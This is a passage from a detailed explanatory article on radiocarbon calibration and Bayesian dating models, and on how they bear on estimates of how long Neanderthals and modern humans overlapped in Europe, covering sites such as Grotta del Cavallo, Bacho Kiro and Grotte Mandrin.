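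The older part of IntCal20 relies mainly on stalagmites from Hulu Cave in China. Water dripping into a cave carries dissolved uranium but almost no thorium. Uranium trapped in a stalagmite decays to thorium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two gives the calendar age of each layer. Researchers also measure the carbon-14 in the same layers. Some of the carbon comes from ancient limestone with no carbon-14 left, which makes the stalagmites' radiocarbon ages about 480 years too old. Researchers calculated this offset from a period covered by both a stalagmite and tree rings, and they assume that the average offset was similar in earlier times.

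Mud from Lake Suigetsu in Japan contains leaves and twigs, which took their carbon directly from the air. The mud formed in yearly layers, but these are not clear everywhere, so researchers dated part of the sequence by matching its carbon-14 to Hulu's. The curve also uses the shells of tiny sea creatures from sediments off Venezuela, Iberia and Pakistan. Seawater contains older carbon than the air, and the difference varies with place and time. IntCal13 corrected for this with a constant value for each site, while IntCal20 uses a computer model of the ocean. Researchers built much of the calendar scale for these sediments by matching climate swings recorded in them to the same swings at Hulu.

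Comparing the records tests their carbon-14 levels better than their calendar ages, because many of those ages depend on Hulu. Muscheler and colleagues note that a slight error in the limestone correction could remain in the curve.

A volcanic eruption in southern Italy, close to the time when the Neanderthals disappeared, provides an independent check on the calibration curve. Wood charred by the Campanian Ignimbrite eruption has a radiocarbon age of 34,290 ± 90 years, which IntCal20 converts to between 39,705 and 39,220 cal BP. Argon dating of the volcanic material gives 39,850 ± 140 years. The two 95% ranges are five years apart, and their midpoints are about 400 years apart. Muscheler and colleagues suggest that the stated uncertainty of one or both dates is too small, or that the curve is slightly wrong at this point. An error of 400 years would matter little for an overlap of 5,000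 years but a great deal for one of 1,000.

### Kauri logs

Bogs in the north of New Zealand contain kauri trunks, some more than 40,000 years old. Their rings provide a yearly record of carbon from the air, but no unbroken chain of trees connects them to the present. Specialists call such a sequence "floating" because they know how many years separate any two rings but not the calendar date of either. To place it in time, they slide it along another record until the ups and downs in carbon-14 match.

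The calendar age assigned to a kauri tree-ring series depends on which record it is matched to. Palmer, Turney and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in refining the global radiocarbon calibration curve using New Zealand kauri*, compared kauri series with three calibration datasets and got considerably different placements. Matching a sequence of almost 1,500 years from Mangawhai to other carbon-14 records puts its start at about 43,500 years ago, but matching it to beryllium-10 in Greenland ice puts it at about 42,500. Muscheler and colleagues conclude that the ice-based placement is probably too young, partly because the Hulu Cave data agree with the older one. IntCal20 includes this sequence and places it at around 43,000 years ago.

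The kauri and Hulu data, together with better statistics, changed the curve substantially. Reimer reports that dates between 34,000 and 42,000 cal BP can be up to 700 years older on IntCal20 than on IntCal13, while those between 42,000 and 50,000 can be more than 1,000 years younger. The last Neanderthals mostly fall in the younger period and the first modern humans in the older one, so the new curve tends to bring their dates closer together and shorten the overlap.

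### Bacho Kiro and Saint-Césaire

Bard and colleagues illustrate this with the oldest directly dated modern human from Bacho Kiro Cave in Bulgaria and a late Neanderthal from Saint-Césaire in western France. The Bulgarian bone has a radiocarbon age of 42,450 ± 510 years, and the French one is 6,250 years younger.

| Scale | Gap between the two fossils | Share of the radiocarbon gap |
|---|---|---|
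| Radiocarbon years | 6,250 ± 910 | 100% |
| Calendar years, IntCal13 | 5,000 ± 860 | 80% |
| Calendar years, IntCal20 | 3,960 ± 710 | 63% |

The paper describes the radiocarbon scale as "compressed by about 60%" on IntCal20, which is misleading. Compressing a gap of 6,250 radiocarbon years by 60% would leave only 2,500 calendar years, but calibration shortens the gap by 37%. The 60% figure may come from the reverse comparison, since the radiocarbon gap is 58% longer than the calendar one.

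The quoted errors are single standard deviations, so the 95% range for the gap on IntCal20 is wide, from about 2,500 to 5,400 years. That range does not account for contamination. If 0.1% of the carbon in the Saint-Césaire sample were modern, the bone would date about 750 radiocarbon years too young, and the true gap would be nearly 500 calendar years shorter.

The two sites are also some 2,000 kilometres apart. The result shows that the two groups overlapped on the continent, with modern humans in Bulgaria well before the last Neanderthals died in France. Bard and colleagues caution that studies of cultural or genetic exchange should compare neighbouring sites within a region.

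### How wiggles widen a date

IntCal20 is smoother than the real history of radiocarbon in the atmosphere. The older records have fewer measurements and larger errors, and stalagmites and sea sediments can blur rapid changes. The published curve is also an average of many possible curves. If a sharp dip appears in all of them but at slightly different dates, averaging flattens it.

Smoothing the calibration curve can bias a date. IntCal13 missed a rapid change about 14,700 years ago, so samples from that time could come out 500 years too young, according to Muscheler and colleagues. Floating tree-ring sequences from northern Italy largely fixed this in IntCal20. But *Improved radiocarbon dating and understanding of Earth's environmental processes during glacial times* (2023), a news report on research led by Sahra Talamo, describes larger radiocarbon swings between 18,475 and 17,350 cal BP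 than IntCal20 shows. The team found them by measuring 33 ancient larches from Revine in north-eastern Italy. These trees are far too young to help date Neanderthals, but they make it likely that the curve is too smooth in other periods.

Talamo and colleagues tested the effect for the time of the overlap by putting newer kauri measurements, which came too late for IntCal20, into the curve without smoothing between 43,977 and 41,116 cal BP. The kauri series has a measurement about every 40 years, with errors of 120 to 220 years. The older records behind the curve have one every 120 to 250 years around 42,000 cal BP, with errors of 250 to 350 years.

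The better kauri data made individual dates less precise, because several calendar dates can share one radiocarbon age where the curve wiggles. A modern human from Bacho Kiro with a radiocarbon age of 40,600 ± 420 years has a 68.3% range of 44,080 to 43,240 cal BP on IntCal20. With the kauri data, the range runs from 44,190 to 43,130 cal BP and splits into five separate pieces. The most likely piece, from 43,690 to 43,360, has a probability of only 26.9%. The IntCal20 range was narrower partly because that curve is smoother.

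Researchers can't tell from a single date which of these pieces contains the true age, but other evidence may rule some out, such as the order of the layers in a cave or the climate in which an animal lived. They can also match a series of samples at known intervals to the wiggles in the curve. A more detailed curve would make this matching more exact.

Much of that detail is still missing. *Advances and limitations in establishing a contiguous high-resolution atmospheric radiocarbon record* (2021) describes seven floating kauri sequences that together span 7,556 years, or 23% of the period between 60,000 and 27,000 years ago. Further logs could raise this to almost 40%. Bronk Ramsey, Adolphi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Development of the Intcal Database* that the group behind the IntCal curves has been rebuilding its public database, partly to make new curves easier to produce. No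 successor to IntCal20 appears to have come out yet.

### One layer, several occupations

Calibration dates the death of an animal or person, but archaeologists still have to work out how long a site was in use. Talamo and colleagues reanalysed a layer at Bacho Kiro that is only 5 to 8 centimetres thick and contains Initial Upper Palaeolithic tools and modern human bones. An earlier model treated the layer as one continuous phase. With the kauri data, that model gives an occupation of 600 years, from 44,670 to 44,070 cal BP.

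The new analysis groups the dates in two ways. In the first, people used the cave in three separate periods between 44,490 and 42,780 cal BP, a span of 1,710 years. The second treats the youngest dates as errors and has two periods of use between 44,630 and 43,860 cal BP, a span of 770 years. The team thinks sediment built up so slowly that traces of separate visits ended up in one thin layer.

The statistical test behind the split is weaker than it looks, because the team noticed clusters in the dates and then tested whether their averages differed. Groups formed by age will nearly always differ in age. Oxygen isotopes in animal teeth give better support, since they point to a cold climate. The 600-year model puts the occupation near the end of a warm phase, while both new versions place some of it in the cold phase that followed. The young date of the youngest human bone remains suspect,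 because its DNA places it among the oldest modern humans in the family tree. Talamo and colleagues consider both versions possible.

The choice barely changes the estimated date when modern humans arrived at Bacho Kiro, but it moves the estimated end of this occupation by more than a thousand years. That changes how long these people could have lived alongside Neanderthals elsewhere in Europe.

### How blurred dates can create an overlap

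Most sites have far fewer good dates than Bacho Kiro. Talamo and colleagues write that the resolution of most dates from this period is so low that "we could suggest" an overlap of about 2,000 years across different regions. The wording is ambiguous, but they are discussing how little such dates can prove, so they most likely mean that imprecision alone could produce an apparent overlap of this length.

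Dating errors alone can create an apparent overlap. Suppose the last Neanderthals left a region just as the first modern humans arrived. Archaeologists date ten Neanderthal bones from just before the change and ten modern human bones from just after it, each with an error of 650 calendar years. By chance, the youngest Neanderthal date will on average be about 1,000 years too young, and the oldest modern human date about 1,000 years too old. Comparing these two dates would give a false overlap of about 2,000 years.

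An error of 650 years is realistic for this period. The calibrated date of the Neanderthal from Fonds-de-Forêt has an error of more than 800 years. The effect is smaller if the bones span a longer time, because fewer of them date from close to the change.

Random dating errors make the overlap look longer than it was, while gaps in the finds make it look shorter. If researchers compare only the latest Neanderthal date with the earliest modern human date, adding further imprecise dates makes the overlap look longer still. A reliable estimate has to use all the dates together and take their errors into account.

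## Combining dates from many sites: the 2014 estimate

Bayesian site models combine all the dates from a site with their errors and the order of the layers. In 2014 Tom Higham and his team built such models for sites across Europe and estimated that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped for 2,600 to 5,400 years. The estimate compares the last Neanderthals anywhere in Europe with the first modern humans at a single cave in southern Italy. It therefore describes overlap on the continent as a whole, not how long the two groups shared any territory.

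### How a Bayesian site model works

Bayes' rule combines the evidence from a measurement with what researchers knew beforehand. In a site model, the measurement is a calibrated date, which gives each calendar year a likelihood depending on how well it fits the sample's radiocarbon age. The prior knowledge is the order of the layers, since in undisturbed ground a lower layer is older than a higher one. For a sample of age *a* from a lower layer and one of age *b* from a higher layer, the rule is

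*P*(*a*, *b*) ∝ *L*₁(*a*) × *L*₂(*b*) × *S*(*a*, *b*),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the two likelihoods, and *S* is 1 if *a* is greater than *b* and 0 if it is not. Any pair of ages that would put the layers in the wrong order gets a probability of zero.

Suppose a cave has three layers. A bone from the bottom layer is equally likely to be 43,000, 42,000 or 41,000 years old, and a bone from the middle layer is equally likely to be 42,000, 41,000 or 40,000. The top layer is volcanic ash that fell 40,500 years ago. The two bones have nine combinations of ages. In three of them the middle bone is at least as old as the bottom one, which contradicts the order of the layers. In three others the middle bone is 40,000 years old, younger than the ash above it.

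That leaves three combinations: 43,000 and 42,000, 43,000 and 41,000, or 42,000 and 41,000. The bottom bone now has a two-thirds chance of being 43,000 years old and a one-third chance of being 42,000. The middle bone has a two-thirds chance of being 41,000 years old and a one-third chance of being 42,000. Each bone now has two possible ages instead of three, without any new measurements.

The method can also produce a narrow date range that is wrong. If an animal had dragged the bottom bone down from the middle layer, the bone's true age might be 41,000 years, which the model has ruled out.

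Real dates have continuous ranges, so there are infinitely many combinations. OxCal, the program most radiocarbon specialists use for this work, approximates the answer by trying a very large number of them.

Several samples from the same layer form a phase. Archaeologists usually don't know their order, so the standard model assumes that their ages are spread evenly over the period when people used the layer. OxCal estimates the start and end of that period, called the boundaries, together with the ages of the samples. The end boundary normally falls somewhat later than the youngest sample, because that sample is unlikely to come from the last visit. If ten perfectly dated bones span 1,800 years, neighbouring bones are 200 years apart in age on average, and the best estimate for the end is about 200 years after the youngest.

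The program also accounts for each date's error, so one stray young date among many has less effect than it would if researchers picked the youngest. Boundaries therefore reduce the distortions that missing finds and measurement errors cause when researchers compare extreme dates.

Some samples give the wrong date for their layer because they are contaminated or have moved between layers. Modellers can give each date a small prior probability of being an outlier, often 5%, and the program then gives it less weight if it disagrees with the others. They can also exclude a date by setting this probability to 100%, as Talamo did for six samples in a model of the French rock shelter of La Ferrassie. Another sample from the site had a 68.2% range of 31,200 to 30,980 cal BP on its own, but 31,110 to 28,770 in the model. The order of the layers can only narrow a range, so the wider range means that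 the model allowed for the date being wrong. The results of a site model therefore depend partly on the modeller's judgement of which layers and samples to trust.

### Forty sites from Spain to Russia

In *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (2014), Higham, Douka and colleagues dated late Mousterian layers and some of the industries that followed them. The 40 sites range from Spain to Russia and include one in Lebanon. The team made 196 radiocarbon measurements on bone, charcoal and shell, and modelled them in OxCal with the IntCal13 calibration curve. Most of the bones came from prey such as deer, bison and mammoth. According to the National Geographic report *Neanderthals Died Out 10,000 Years Earlier Than Thought* (Vergano, 2014), they had cut marks from a type of stone blade that Neanderthals used. Higham said some bones in earlier studies were only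 loosely connected with Neanderthals.

The team first modelled each site separately to get a probability distribution for the end of the Mousterian there. They then grouped these end dates into one phase, treating them like bones from a single layer. The phase's end boundary estimates that the Mousterian ended at the last site between 41,030 and 39,260 cal BP at 95.4% probability, or between 40,800 and 40,000 at 68.2%. At every site, the Mousterian ended before 40,000 cal BP. The overall range extends later because the boundary allows for later sites that nobody has found or dated.

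The team also ran the model with the end dates of the Châtelperronian included, assuming that Neanderthals made it. The range became 40,890 to 39,220 cal BP. The limits moved by only 140 and 40 years, so the dispute over who made the Châtelperronian barely affects the estimated date of the last Neanderthals.

Azvolinsky, in *When the Neanderthals Disappeared*, a news report in The Scientist, wrote that the study narrowed the timing of the extinction to "a span of 2,000 years". That span is the uncertainty about when the last Neanderthal site ended, but it is easy to misread as the time the Neanderthals took to die out.

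The dates for individual sites suggest that it took longer. At Fumane in north-eastern Italy, the Uluzzian replaced the Mousterian between 44,800 and 43,950 cal BP. At Mochi and Bombrini, on the Italian–French border, the Mousterian lasted until between 41,460 and 40,500 cal BP, which is 2,490 to 4,300 years longer by these ranges. The Mousterian also ended considerably later at Abric Romaní and L'Arbreda in northern Spain than at Fumane. The Châtelperronian began at Arcy-sur-Cure in France while people at Abric Romaní and at Geissenklösterle in Germany were still making Mousterian tools.

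None of these differences shows that the two populations lived side by side. At Mochi and Bombrini, the Aurignacian arrived only after a gap in occupation. If different groups had taken turns in the same cave, layers of a transitional industry should lie between Mousterian ones, but Higham and colleagues found almost no solid evidence of this at any site. They concluded that the populations had lived in a mosaic of separate areas for several thousand years. In their view, modern humans with the Uluzzian industry first occupied limited areas, and the makers of the Aurignacian followed a few millennia later.

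### Where the 2,600 to 5,400 years come from

The team used the Europe-wide range of 40,890 to 39,220 cal BP for the disappearance of the Neanderthals. They used the start of the Uluzzian at Grotta del Cavallo, the cave in the heel of Italy with the two disputed milk teeth, for the arrival of modern humans. The start date came from *On the chronology of the Uluzzian* (Douka, Higham and colleagues, 2014), which concludes that the industry reached Italy and Greece shortly before 45,000 years ago. The overlap study puts modern humans in Mediterranean Europe by about 45,000 to 43,000 cal BP.

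The published estimate of the overlap, calculated from the full probability distributions, is 2,600 to 5,400 years. This is narrower than the 2,110 to 5,780 years found by subtracting the extremes of the ranges for the arrival and end dates, because the two dates are unlikely to both be at opposite extremes. A program can allow for this by drawing one possible arrival date and one possible end date at random, subtracting them, and repeating this many thousands of times. The middle 95.4% of the results form the range.

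The estimated overlap therefore runs from the arrival of modern humans at one cave, Cavallo, to the date of the latest Neanderthals anywhere between the Atlantic and the Black Sea. At Cavallo, the Mousterian layers lie below the Uluzzian, so the Neanderthals had already left the cave when the overlap began.

The team nevertheless wrote that there had been "ample time" for the two groups to exchange ideas and possibly genes. In support, they noted that the Uluzzian and Châtelperronian industries began and ended at similar times. Neanderthals might have begun making the Châtelperronian under the influence of modern humans, or modern humans might have made both industries. The calculation cannot show that such exchanges were possible, because it does not include where the two groups lived at any given time.

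### How secure is the end date?

A single-phase model assumes that the sites' end dates are spread evenly over time and then stop abruptly, but dying populations more often thin out. The University of Oxford press release *Neanderthals and modern humans ‘overlapped’ in Europe for up to 5,400 years* suggests that Neanderthals may have survived in dwindling populations in pockets of the continent. If so, there would be few late sites, with long gaps between their end dates. The model bases its estimate on the average gap, so it could put the end of the Neanderthals too early. OxCal can also model a phase that tails off, which would fit such a decline better.

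The end date also depends on fewer than the full 40 sites. The team's chart of when the Mousterian ended has only twenty entries, one of which stands for eight caves in northern Spain. It omits seven sites in the centre, east and south of Iberia, including those in the supposed southern refuge.

The team could not reproduce any of the late dates from southern Iberia and concluded that many of them were too young. But they also wrote that it was unclear how long Neanderthals had survived there without more dates. Higham sounded more certain when he told The Scientist that they had "found no evidence supporting the survival of late Neanderthals in Iberia". The two statements are compatible, because the old evidence for late survival had proved unreliable but the team did not yet have enough good dates to show when Neanderthals disappeared from the region. The model's end date is therefore an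 estimate for the rest of Europe, and Neanderthals could still have survived later in southern Iberia.

The study also left out the Szeletian and the Bohunician, two transitional industries of central and eastern Europe, and late Mousterian finds reported from the edge of the Arctic. If Neanderthals made any of these tools after about 39,000 years ago, the end date is too early. Archaeologists now usually count the Bohunician as part of the Initial Upper Palaeolithic, which they link to modern humans, so including it could have made the arrival date earlier and the overlap longer.

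The palaeoanthropologist Erik Trinkaus told Vergano that parts of the study were "wrong" and that some samples had not come from Neanderthal layers. Rachel Wood, a radiocarbon specialist on the team, replied that the dates agreed with independently dated volcanic ash and got younger from the bottom of the sites to the top. Ten years earlier, she said, the dates had often been completely mixed.

Her reply is good evidence that the dates are sound, but it only partly answers Trinkaus. Dates can be in perfect order even if archaeologists have assigned a layer to the wrong people. If modern humans left some of the youngest samples, the Neanderthals would have disappeared earlier than estimated and the overlap would have been shorter. Vergano does not say which sites Trinkaus had in mind, so it is hard to judge how much his objection would change. Trinkaus also dismissed the main finding as old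 news, on the grounds that researchers had long known the disappearance was slow and complex.

Contamination could have had the same effect. The team cleaned the bone collagen by ultrafiltration, but some bones had only about 1% collagen left, and cleaning is unreliable below that level. Hydroxyproline dating later gave ages several thousand years older for the Neanderthal bones from Spy in Belgium, one of the 40 sites. Dates from the other sites may also be too young.

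The change from IntCal13 to IntCal20 affects both ends of the overlap. If the end date became 700 years earlier and the arrival date 1,000 years later, shifts of a size that the new curve can produce, the overlap would fall from between 2,600 and 5,400 years to between 900 and 3,700. This example only illustrates how sensitive the estimate is, because the real shifts depend on where the dates fall on the curve. The dates from Cavallo are also on seashells, which need a separate marine calibration. A proper correction would require running all the models again.

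The end date has nonetheless held up well. In a commentary on the study, the archaeologist William Davies wrote that future researchers would have to "try hard" to show that Neanderthals had survived in Europe after 40,000 years ago. More than ten years later, *Buca della Iena and Grotta del Capriolo* still gives about 40,000 cal BP as the date when Neanderthals disappeared across Europe, while allowing that some may have survived later.

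### The teeth and beads of Grotta del Cavallo

The arrival date has been harder to settle. The archaeologist Arturo Palma di Cesnola excavated Cavallo in the 1960s and reported two human milk molars from the Uluzzian layer E. One came from the base of the layer, called EIII, and the other from 15 to 20 centimetres higher. In 1967 he and an anthropologist identified the lower tooth as modern human and the upper one as Neanderthal. Most scholars later took both to be Neanderthal.

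In *Early dispersal of modern humans in Europe and implications for Neanderthal behaviour* (2011), Benazzi, Douka and colleagues traced part of that view to an apparent swap of the lower tooth's length and width. They scanned both teeth with X-rays and compared their outlines and enamel with those of other milk molars. Neanderthal molars have thin enamel relative to the dentine beneath it. To compare this relative thickness across teeth of different sizes, the team divided the average thickness of the enamel by the square root of the area of the dentine.

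| Tooth | Cavallo | Neanderthals | Recent modern humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower find (first molar) | 11.80 | 6.61–7.93 (six teeth) | 8.66–11.36 (eight teeth) |
| Upper find (second molar) | 14.28 | 9.60–12.39 (nine teeth) | 11.43–18.00 (23 teeth) |

All six Neanderthal first molars have lost enamel through wear and the lower Cavallo tooth has not, so that comparison is not quite fair. The team estimated that similar wear would reduce the tooth's index to about 11, still far above the Neanderthal range. The upper find is heavily worn but still has thicker enamel than any of the Neanderthal second molars. The outlines of both teeth also matched those of modern humans, each with a probability above 90%. The comparison groups are small, but both methods gave the same result.

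The teeth were harder to date. The bones at Cavallo had no collagen left and the excavators had kept no charcoal, so the team dated eight seashells of a kind that people at the site had pierced or snapped to make beads. A Bayesian model based on the shells put layer EIII between 45,010 and 43,380 cal BP at 68.2% probability, and between 47,530 and 43,000 at 95.4%. The often quoted age of 45,000 to 43,000 years for the teeth is close to the narrower range. At the usual 95% level, the lower tooth could be more than 2,000 years older than that.

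The Uluzzian begins in level EIII, but none of the eight shells came from that level, according to the list in *Analysis of Site Formation and Assemblage Integrity* (Zilhão, Banks and colleagues, 2015). The lowest shell came from the level above and is about 40,000 radiocarbon years old. The model calculated the age of EIII mainly from the order of the layers, so the start date for the Uluzzian is wrong if that order is wrong.

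Zilhão and colleagues argue that the layers were badly disturbed in the part of the cave where the teeth were found. Their main evidence is a large pit that later people dug from a higher level down through the Uluzzian, almost to the Mousterian. Palma di Cesnola first noticed it in 1964, after he had already excavated part of the affected area as if it were intact. Excavators in the 1980s found that the pit took up almost all of the early trench and that rodents had burrowed through it.

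Several finds support the idea that material had moved. One shell bead from the supposedly Uluzzian layer D is only 19,685 ± 75 radiocarbon years old. The 1960s collection also includes eight small bladelets typical of the Protoaurignacian and Aurignacian. Five came from layer E, two of them from its base. Zilhão and colleagues also checked the codes that the excavators had written on the stone tools. Each code should refer to a single spot in the trench, but 17 of the 143 appeared on tools assigned to two or more levels. They concluded that Palma di Cesnola had moved some finds to the layer where he thought they belonged.

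The records of the teeth are confusing too. The 1963 field report mentions a human milk tooth from the top of layer D. Zilhão and colleagues think this could be the tooth later assigned to layer E. The 1964 report describes a child's molar with a pronounced extra cusp, but no published tooth fits that description. Zilhão and colleagues concluded that the teeth cannot show who made the Uluzzian.

They also point out that a shell bead gives only a maximum age for the people who used it, because they may have picked up an old shell on the beach. At Fumane, one shell is at least 1,250 radiocarbon years older than charcoal from a lower level, but at Riparo Mochi the time between the shellfish dying and people using the shells was too short to matter. If the people of Cavallo used old shells, they arrived later than the dates suggest and the overlap was shorter.

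Defenders of the site, including Benazzi and colleagues, maintain that the teeth come from a secure context. According to Zilhão and colleagues, the defenders argue that the excavators dug out the pit separately and that volcanic ash sealed the Uluzzian layers. Zilhão and colleagues reply that the ash was missing from parts of the trench, and that a sealed layer could not contain a bead more than 15,000 years younger than the layer itself.

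*Chronometric data and stratigraphic evidence support discontinuity between Neanderthals and early Homo sapiens* (Higham, Frouin and colleagues, 2024) adds a way to date the Uluzzian using volcanic ash instead of shells. The ash below the Uluzzian matches an eruption on the island of Pantelleria 45,500 ± 1,000 years ago, and the ash above it comes from the Campanian Ignimbrite eruption 39,850 ± 140 years ago. Where both ash layers are intact, the Uluzzian must fall between these dates. It is therefore unlikely to have started much before 46,000 years ago, which is consistent with the shell dates.

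The ash cannot show that the teeth came from an intact part of the layer. Their position in the cave does not seem well established, although their modern shape does. Zilhão and colleagues accept that the Uluzzian began about 45,000 years ago, so the dispute is mainly about who made it. They favoured Neanderthals partly because the oldest clearly modern human fossil then known in Europe was less than 41,400 years old. Older modern human remains from Bacho Kiro have since invalidated that argument, but they do not prove that modern humans made the Uluzzian. *From Neandertals to modern humans* concludes that without DNA or further human remains, researchers can only weigh the archaeological arguments.

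If modern humans did not make the Uluzzian, the 2014 calculation loses its starting point. The overlap would shrink to around 2,000 years if counted from the arrival of the Protoaurignacian about 42,000 years ago. But Bacho Kiro now provides an earlier start that does not depend on Cavallo. On IntCal20, the fossils from Bacho Kiro and Saint-Césaire that Bard and colleagues compared are about 2,500 to 5,400 years apart, almost the same as the 2014 figure. The close match is partly coincidence, since the age difference between two individuals is not the same as the time between an arrival and an extinction. The comparison still makes a continental overlap of several thousand years likely, even if the Cavallo teeth turn out to be unusable as evidence.

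Neanderthals and modern humans may not have overlapped at all in southern Italy. Higham, Frouin and colleagues obtained 74 radiocarbon and 31 luminescence dates from Cavallo and three other sites. Luminescence dating measures how long mineral grains have been buried, and its errors here are usually between 2,000 and 4,000 years, so it cannot detect a short overlap by itself. The team used models that combine the dates with the order of the layers, and concluded that the Neanderthals had probably disappeared from the region before modern humans arrived. *The Human Remains From the MIS 6 Site of Grotta Del Poggio*, from 2025, instead places the last Neanderthals in southern Italy at about 43,000 cal BP and the arrival of modern humans in Italy at about 44,000 to 43,000 years ago, which leaves a brief overlap with little or no contact.

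## Fossils and proteins: who made which layers, and when modern humans arrived

To estimate an overlap, researchers need to know when modern humans arrived and which population left each layer. Human bones and teeth can answer both questions. A skull from Greece may be evidence that modern humans visited briefly about 210,000 years ago, but the oldest directly dated modern human bones from the period of the overlap are about 45,000 years old. A child's tooth from Grotte Mandrin in France may mean that modern humans were there 54,000 years ago, but nobody has dated the tooth itself or recovered DNA from it.

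### Identifying fragments of bone

Most bones in a cave layer are splinters that nobody can identify by shape. A method called ZooMS (zooarchaeology by mass spectrometry) identifies them by their collagen, which differs slightly between kinds of animal. The laboratory extracts collagen from a small sample and adds an enzyme that cuts the protein chains at particular amino acids. A mass spectrometer weighs the pieces, called peptides. If two species have different amino acids at some point in the chain, the peptides from that point usually differ in weight. The laboratory compares the sample's peptide weights with those of known animals. *Magdalenian and Epimagdalenian chronology and palaeoenvironments at Kůlna Cave, Moravia, Czech Republic* describes a typical use of the method on five bones that could have come from either reindeer or red deer.

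ZooMS can pick out a human fragment among thousands of animal ones, but it can't distinguish a Neanderthal from a modern human, because their collagen gives the same set of weights. Researchers usually use mitochondrial DNA to tell them apart. Each cell has many copies of it, so it survives more often than the rest of the genome, and late Neanderthals and modern humans had clearly different versions. But it comes only from the mother, so it can't show whether someone had mixed ancestry. Some rarer bone proteins also differ between the two populations, and laboratories can read the order of their amino acids.

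Molecular tests sometimes overturn an identification based on shape. Specialists had classified a jaw from Riparo Mezzena, a rock shelter in the Monti Lessini, as Neanderthal, and some saw the site as a possible place of interbreeding. *Direct radiocarbon dating and genetic analyses on the purported Neanderthal mandible* showed that it came from a modern human. The study also found no evidence of Neanderthals in 11 of the 13 other fragments it tested.

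### Bacho Kiro and Ranis

Bacho Kiro Cave lies in the Balkan Mountains of Bulgaria, about 70 kilometres south of the Danube. *Curated character of the Initial Upper Palaeolithic lithic artefact assemblages* describes excavations in the 1930s, in the 1970s and from 2015 to 2021. In 2020 Hublin and colleagues reported a human tooth and several bone fragments from the most recent excavation. ZooMS had picked out the fragments, and mitochondrial DNA showed they came from modern humans. Helen Fewlass and colleagues dated four of the bones from the layer with Initial Upper Palaeolithic tools, and Talamo and colleagues list the dates, calibrated with IntCal20.

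| Radiocarbon age | Calendar range at 95.4% (cal BP) |
|---|---|
| 42,450 ± 510 | 45,930–44,420 |
| 41,850 ± 480 | 45,550–43,940 |
| 40,600 ± 420 | 44,400–42,990 |
| 39,750 ± 380 | 43,930–42,580 |

Modern humans were therefore almost certainly in Bulgaria by 44,400 years ago. The two oldest dates from human remains belong to a group of 17 dates from this layer and its lower edge, all between 41,080 and 42,450 radiocarbon years, so the arrival date doesn't depend on a single bone.

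The Ilsenhöhle, a cave at Ranis in Thuringia, Germany, has layers containing leaf-shaped stone points of the Lincombian–Ranisian–Jerzmanowician, an industry found from Britain to Poland that many archaeologists had attributed to late Neanderthals. In 2024 Dorothea Mylopotamitaki and colleagues identified human bones from these layers from their proteins and shape. Mitochondrial DNA showed that the bones belonged to modern humans, and radiocarbon dates on them put modern humans in central Europe by about 45,000 years ago. The industry is now evidence for early modern humans in northern Europe rather than late Neanderthals.

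The human remains from the Balkans and central Europe were identified as modern human from their DNA. Zilhão, d'Errico and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Driven Paradigm Shift for the Middle-to-Upper Palaeolithic Transition*, object that the remains are "morphologically undiagnostic", meaning that their shape does not show which population they belonged to. That fairly describes most of the fragments, but the identification depends on DNA, and nuclear genomes from both sites have since confirmed it. A few sites cannot prove that modern humans made all the similar tool collections elsewhere in Europe, which is a better reason for caution.

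### The tooth from Grotte Mandrin

Grotte Mandrin is a rock shelter above the Rhône valley. Its deposits are three metres deep and have yielded nearly 60,000 stone objects, more than 70,000 animal remains and, by 2022, nine human teeth from at least seven people. Slimak, Zanolli and colleagues (2022) identified one of these teeth as modern human in *Modern human incursion into Neanderthal territories 54,000 years ago at Mandrin, France*. The tooth comes from layer E, which has an unusual stone tool industry called the Neronian, with blades and very small, standardised points, some only a centimetre long.

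| Layer | Industry | Human teeth in the study | Modelled age at 95.4% (cal BP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Protoaurignacian | none | begins 44,000–41,550 |
| C to B2 | Mousterian | two, Neanderthal | ends 44,500–42,250 |
| D | Mousterian | two Neanderthal and one fragment | 54,950–50,050 |
| E | Neronian | one, modern human | 56,800–51,700 |
| F | Mousterian | one, Neanderthal | 69,150–55,850 |

If the identification is right, modern humans lived at Mandrin between two periods of Neanderthal occupation and returned about 10,000 years later.

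The tooth is the crown of an upper second milk molar. Slimak and colleagues scanned it with X-rays and measured the surface where the enamel meets the dentine, which differs in shape between Neanderthals and modern humans. Chewing had worn away three tips of the dentine, so they reconstructed them in three ways, one of which used Neanderthal teeth as the model. All three versions fell among modern humans of the last Ice Age and outside the Neanderthal range. They got the same result when they analysed only the rear part of the crown, some of which needed no reconstruction.

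The researchers first tested six horse teeth from the site for DNA. It was so poorly preserved that they decided not to damage the human teeth by testing them too.

### How luminescence dates the layer

Layer E is too old for radiocarbon dating. Every new measurement from it and the layers below gave only a minimum age. An earlier measurement from the same level had given 33,300 ± 230 radiocarbon years. By the formula for radiocarbon age, contamination with about 1.4% modern carbon would be enough to make a sample near the method's limit appear that young.

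The team therefore used luminescence dating. Natural radioactivity in the ground gives each buried mineral grain a small, steady dose of radiation, and quartz stores part of the energy in its crystals. Sunlight releases this energy and sets the clock back to zero. In the laboratory, researchers stimulate the grains with light, measure the glow they give off and work out the total dose since burial. The age is

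age = total dose ÷ dose per year.

If a grain has absorbed 108 grays (the unit of radiation dose) at 2 grays per thousand years, it has been buried for 54,000 years. If the actual rate was 5% higher, at 2.1 grays, it has been buried for only about 51,400 years. The rate is hard to know exactly because water in the sediment absorbs some of the radiation. A related method, thermoluminescence, dates the last time a piece of flint was heated to about 400 °C, for example in a hearth.

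Incomplete exposure to sunlight can cause a larger error. Some grains keep part of an earlier dose, so grains from the same sample give different results, and researchers need a statistical model to choose between them. For one layer at the French site of La Ferrassie, *Pluridisciplinary evidence for burial for the La Ferrassie 8 Neandertal child* reports an age of 43,000 ± 6,000 years with a model that relies on the grains with the smallest doses, and 54,000 ± 3,000 years with another. Radiocarbon dates from the layer agree with the younger age. The two results differ by 11,000 years, more than the age difference between the Mandrin layer and the oldest human bones at Bacho Kiro.

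Such an error seems unlikely at Mandrin, and layer E seems to be more than 50,000 years old. Laboratories in Oxford and Adelaide dated the quartz separately, and a third laboratory in France dated burnt flint from the base of the deposits. The team then combined the luminescence dates, the radiocarbon dates and the order of the layers in a Bayesian model. The radiocarbon results are also evidence against a much younger age. A bone 45,000 calendar years old has a radiocarbon age of about 42,000, which a good laboratory can measure, so clean bones from layer E would have given definite ages if the layer were that young.

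### Doubts about the tooth and the tools

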